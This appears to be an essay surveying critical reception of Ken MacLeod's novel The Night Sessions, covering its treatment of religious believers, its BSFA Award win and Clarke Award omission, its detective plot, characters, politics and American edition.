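Rejection seems to be the most important of these causes, because it is the only one that applies both to Hardcastle and to the robots in the woods. It made them ready to listen, and Livingston's sect then offered the angriest of them a list of enemies. Allie reasonably wished that MacLeod had explored what first draws robots, or people, to faith. The robots' first questions to Campbell are the most interesting moment in the process, but the prologue covers them in only a few lines of his confession.

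### Is the novel fair to believers?

Clarke finds something mechanical about Campbell, which is ironic in a man who preaches to robots. He seems to live by maxims and speaks as if he had rehearsed. She isn't sure whether this is a useful comment on what fundamentalism does to people, "a needless weighting of the dice towards the secular", or both. Cloggie has nearly the opposite complaint, that Campbell is too nice and too eager to be talked out of his prejudices, as if MacLeod couldn't bring himself to create an obviously intelligent character with a proper fundamentalist's nasty beliefs.

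Campbell and Jessica, the DJ's girlfriend, both make good points in the prologue's nightclub scene. Jessica tells Campbell that he came because he secretly likes the idea of the place, and later that he condemns it because he finds its temptations easy to resist. He correctly points out that these can't both be true. MacLeod then undercuts his point by having him reflect on how easy it is to get on with Arlene, the man in the frilly dress, and giving him a coughing fit. Jessica also wins the argument about the Bible. She says she would take his objection to cross-dressing seriously if he were just as much against prawn cocktails and weren't wearing polyester-mix socks. The Old Testament also forbids shellfish and mixed fabrics, and Campbell has no reply.

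Near the end, contradictions in the Bible destroy his faith. The Ohuiginn blog's post *Book* calls this "ludicrous" and says it relies on a literalism that a certain kind of atheist shares with only the most extreme Protestant sects. Graeme, a Goodreads reviewer, was also unsure about a character's sudden change of heart, presumably this one. But Simon Mcleish, another Goodreads reviewer, found in the novel a critique of biblical literalism that he had never seen before.

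The objection about extreme sects is weaker than it looks, because Campbell belongs to one. He has ruled out fossils, starlight and every other kind of evidence, so his faith rests on the text alone, and only a flaw in the text could destroy it. The speed of his collapse is harder to defend, because a man who can explain away a fossil footprint as a footprint-shaped stone ought to be able to reconcile two awkward verses. On reflection, *Book* saw the collapse as a joke about old films in which the hero makes a robot blow a fuse by showing it a contradiction. Here the contradiction defeats a human being, while the robots have no trouble with it.

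Reviewers disagree about the rest of the book as well. Alan Robson, writing for the Science Fiction and Fantasy Association of New Zealand, shared MacLeod's dislike of fundamentalism but called it "a sitting duck" and the novel "a bit preachy". Zilich thought the early chapters teased both Christians and secularists, but that by the middle the book was teasing only the Christians. Allie liked the variety of believers. She found Campbell infuriating at times but not a bad person, and she contrasted the violent characters with Grace Mazvabo, the religious professor. The first people to die are also believers, a priest and a bishop. The secular state isn't innocent either, although Jamie, another reader on Goodreads, thought MacLeod should have made its repression of religion more appalling.

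Mazvabo is the best evidence for the defence. Clarke calls her "insightful and wrongheaded by turns" and much more human than Campbell, though she has a far smaller part. She is also right about something the police badly need to know. But in the lines Clarke quotes, she defends the Church for its place in Scotland's history, ever since Columba brought the faith across the Irish Sea in his coracle, not because its teachings are true. An atheist could agree with all of this, even her picture of the Church as "a perpetual grey cloud drizzling on the nation's spirit".

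## Which awards did the novel win, and what did critics make of it?

*The Night Sessions* won the British Science Fiction Association (BSFA) Award for the best novel of 2008. MacLeod had won the award before, for *The Sky Road* (1999), according to SF Encyclopedia. BSFA members vote for the winner, as do, in recent years, members of Eastercon, the British national science fiction convention. Often not many of them vote, according to SF Encyclopedia's *British Science Fiction Association Award*.

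Vector (2009), the BSFA's journal, published the BSFA Award shortlist in January 2009. *The Night Sessions* was one of only four novels on it, because several books had tied for fifth place. The others were Stephen Baxter's *Flood*, Nick Harkaway's *The Gone-Away World* and Neal Stephenson's *Anathem*. In the comments, one reader called the list "solid if uninspiring", and others would rather have seen Patrick Ness's *The Knife of Never Letting Go* on it. Orbit, the novel's publisher, urged its readers to "vote early and vote often" in *Ken MacLeod’s THE NIGHT SESSIONS shortlisted for BSFA Award* (2009).

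The American fantasy writer Tim Powers presented the award on 11 April, at that year's Eastercon in Bradford. According to SFScope's *2008 BSFA Award Winners* (2009), MacLeod himself presented the non-fiction award, which went to Farah Mendlesohn's *Rhetorics of Fantasy*.

### The Clarke Award and the other MacLeod

The novel neither won nor was shortlisted for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, Britain's best-known juried prize for science fiction. A panel of judges that varies from year to year chooses both the shortlist and the winner, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Arthur C Clarke Award*. Publishers submit the books, and MacLeod's novel is one of the forty-six titles in Vector's *2009 arthur c clarke award submissions* (2009), so the judges had the chance to consider it. That was the first year the organisers released the full list of submissions.

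The five judges reduced the forty-six to six, none of them from Orbit. In the comments on Vector's *The 2009 Arthur C Clarke Award Shortlist* (2009), a bookseller was "quite surprised" that *The Night Sessions* had missed out. The historian Edward James, twice a Clarke judge, reviewed the shortlist for Strange Horizons. He listed seven other novels he would not have been surprised to find on it, including MacLeod's, which had won the BSFA Award. He was much less impressed by some of the shortlisted books, and thought Mark Wernham's satire *Martin Martin's on the Other Side* was probably a little above average.

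Not everyone thought *The Night Sessions* belonged on the shortlist. Before the shortlist came out, a commenter at Vector said that it and five other submissions were not "really shortlist material". The judges left it out but shortlisted one of the other five, Alastair Reynolds's *House of Suns*.

*Song of Time* by Ian R. MacLeod, a different writer, won the Clarke on 29 April. It is about an elderly concert violinist putting her memories in order so that a computer can preserve them. People might easily confuse the two authors, because their books are next to each other on the alphabetical list of submissions and each won a British award for the best science fiction novel of 2008 within the same three weeks. The Science Fiction Awards Database credits Ken MacLeod with six novels shortlisted for the Clarke, including *The Execution Channel* in 2008, the year before.

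The two books finished next to each other again that summer in the readers' poll run by the American magazine *Locus*. *The Night Sessions* came 17th out of nineteen science fiction novels and *Song of Time* 18th, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2009*. *Anathem* won. The low placings are probably weak evidence of how readers rated the two books, since neither was easy to buy in the United States. The magazine's own contributors had put both on its recommended reading list for 2008.

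### Does the detective story work?

The first reviews appeared in September 2008, and the publisher, Orbit, selected favourable remarks from them for *Review round-up* (2008). SciFiNow liked the fast pace, and BBC Focus enjoyed MacLeod's "gloriously mordant sense for the absurd". Daniel Coysh of the Morning Star, a left-wing daily, read the book for its politics and judged MacLeod a great writer who transcended the genre. Reviewers outside this selection also liked the setting. Healey, who gave the novel four and a half stars out of five in April 2009, found its world believable and coherent. Cloggie enjoyed the police technology, which includes shared wikis and computer graphics laid over the real street, and compared it to Charles Stross's *Halting State*.

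Ian Sales made the most detailed criticism of the plot in *Gods and Robots* (2009). He thought the book mostly failed as a crime novel and mostly succeeded as science fiction. He argues that the genres handle information in opposite ways: a science fiction novel has to explain its world as it goes along so that the reader understands why the ending follows, while a crime novel withholds information for the reader to work out. In *The Night Sessions*, he says, explanations of the Faith Wars and their aftermath keep interrupting the investigation, and the mystery prevents MacLeod from explaining what a science fiction reader needs to know.

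Sales also complained that the prologue introduces the villains, so the reader already knows them while Ferguson is still stumbling towards them. He conceded that this is partly a trick, because the book is more of a "whydunnit" and the real motive stays hidden for much of the story. But he thought that Ferguson uncovers the conspiracy more by luck than by police work, and that the last big revelation happens offstage, with one character simply telling another about it.

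Sales's rule about the genres is too strict. In the 1950s, Isaac Asimov wrote fair detective stories about robots that explained a future society while hiding a murderer in it. Reviewers also disagreed about whether the explanations in The Night Sessions get in the way. Healey thought the plot justified them and that most of the world emerged naturally from events. Publishers Weekly called the book a "visionary fusion" of the two genres. The complaint about Ferguson's luck is harder to answer, though MacLeod may have intended something like it. He told Winter that in his near-future political novels he deliberately used characters who "really didn't have much in the way of a big picture", and a detective like that will sometimes stumble. But this doesn't make the stumbling more satisfying to readers of detective stories, who expect the detective to earn the solution.

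### Flat characters and a very large ending

Eric Brown's review in The Guardian, as quoted by Orthofer, praised the novel's "solid characterisation", and io9's reviewer thought the characters' "believable, messy lives" made the speculation feel real. Clarke largely disagreed, calling most of the characters "background plot devices at best" and attributing any depth they had to the reader's familiarity with the type. She made a partial exception for Ferguson, whose decency she thought humanised the book, but she found him too placid to give it much energy.

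Healey loved the novel but still found the characters "extremely shallow", and wrote that the most interesting thing about them is what they believe. She didn't mind, but she warned readers who wanted emotional depth that they wouldn't find it. The complaint is probably right, since an admirer and a sceptic made it independently. The shallowness matters less here than it would in most novels, because the book is about what people believe.

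Clarke's larger objection was that the book, which is short and sparsely written, is too thin for its ideas. She had admired the same brevity and sparse prose in *The Execution Channel*, but that novel had a strong central thread and a setting close enough to the present for readers to fill in the gaps. The world of 2037 is much further from ours, and she wanted to know what it feels like to live there. She would have liked more about New Zealand, for instance, where the American exiles have been narrowing what counts as acceptable Christianity. Allie also wanted more about the world and about characters she felt she barely knew.

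Orthofer, who gave the book a B in December 2013, thought its "fairly pedestrian" criminal investigation didn't prepare readers for a subject as big as robot self-consciousness, or for an ending that raises the stakes considerably. The novel felt to him like a slice of a bigger story. SF Encyclopedia describes a similar difficulty across MacLeod's work, where the stories have to end but the debates they open are not easily settled.

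Some critics defended the ending. Stoddard thought that MacLeod had found an unexpected but logical religious issue and used it to tie together every element of the setting. Healey felt a "shiver of excitement" at the explanation. Even Clarke, who thought the race against time began too late, called the conclusion brave and was glad to see a novelist follow his premise through. Critics objected mostly to what comes before the ending. A longer book might have met their objections, but the hardback already has 324 pages, and adding more would have made it rather long for a police procedural.

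### The politics, and whether they have dated

Brown called the novel "a stunning indictment of fundamentalism of all kinds", a line Orbit soon quoted. He thought MacLeod's great strength was showing how belief systems can corrupt people. Reviewers disagreed about the novel's secular society, as well as about whether MacLeod is fair to believers. io9's reviewer saw a hopeful story in which religion has lost its hold on politics and ethical values have survived, "even among atheists". Stoddard, writing for the Libertarian Futurist Society, was more uneasy. He found the motives of American fundamentalists disturbingly similar to those of Islamic radicals, and he would like to live in a society where religion was purely private, but the violence that creates this society in the novel made it hard for him to want it.

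Stoddard's unease fits the book better, because MacLeod gives the job of protecting this peaceful society to a man who is ashamed of how he helped create it. io9's reviewer noticed this too, and described a population haunted by memories of the God squads, but still favored the happier reading.

A near-future novel about the war on terror was likely to age, and some reviewers thought this one already had. Cloggie found the Faith Wars "dated already", a by-product of the Bush and Blair years, and thought MacLeod gave too few details to make such an extreme reaction against religion quite believable. Sales cited the critic John Clute's idea that every science fiction novel has three dates, which are when it was written, when it is set, and the time it is really about, and he thought this novel was really about the time it was written. He called it very good in 2009, but wondered how it would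 read in five years.

The novelist Neal Asher enjoyed the book but thought its science had dated too. In *Night Session*, he objected that an essential part of the plot depends on embryonic stem cells, when researchers were already turning to adult ones. This is a fair point, since the Christian objection to embryonic cells helps Hardcastle pass as a maimed veteran. Asher was wrong, though, to count the novel's global warming among the things that had gone out of date.

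Later reviewers partly answered Sales's question. In February 2012, Publishers Weekly found the novel "just as powerful and timely" as when it first appeared, and expected it to stay relevant for as long as people killed each other in the name of God. Orthofer, who read it almost five years after Sales, had plenty of criticisms but none about its age, and he found the killers' reasoning "all too familiar". The particular wars may have dated faster than the religious anger they produced.

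### The American edition

American readers waited more than three years for an American edition. In 2008, io9 regretted that there was no word of one, because this was "precisely the kind of book that US audiences need to be reading". Stoddard paid extra to order his copy from a shop in London, and hoped that Tor, MacLeod's usual American publisher, would publish the book. The Locus poll listing includes a 2009 Tor edition, but it seems never to have appeared.

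Pyr published the novel in the United States as a paperback in April 2012. Pyr suited the book because it was the science fiction imprint of Prometheus Books, a publisher best known for humanism and scepticism. Doerr (2012), in *Night Sessions*, recommended the new edition on a secular humanist blog as a fast-paced mystery and listed the separation of church and state among its attractions, along with terrorism and climate change.

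The edition also reached people who had never read MacLeod, including the blogger behind Val's Random Comments, who had kept him on a wishlist for years and liked the novel's combination of a detailed future society, familiar elements of crime fiction and funny conversations. The Los Angeles Review of Books ran a review by the novelist Paul McAuley, as Winter mentions in the introduction to his interview. McAuley's *The Quiet War* had been on the Clarke shortlist that left MacLeod out.

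The novel's documented readers come mostly from science fiction, with a few humanists, socialists and libertarians drawn by the politics. Machinal has written a literary study of its robots. SF Encyclopedia describes the novel and *The Execution Channel* as probably MacLeod's "most direct and angry" writing. MacLeod similarly told Winter that he had been writing space operas until his anger at the way the world was going "got the better of me again".

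Sales ended his 2009 review by saying that MacLeod wrote very good science fiction novels but that readers had "yet to see his best". Years later, Sales called *The Corporation Wars* "superior science fiction".
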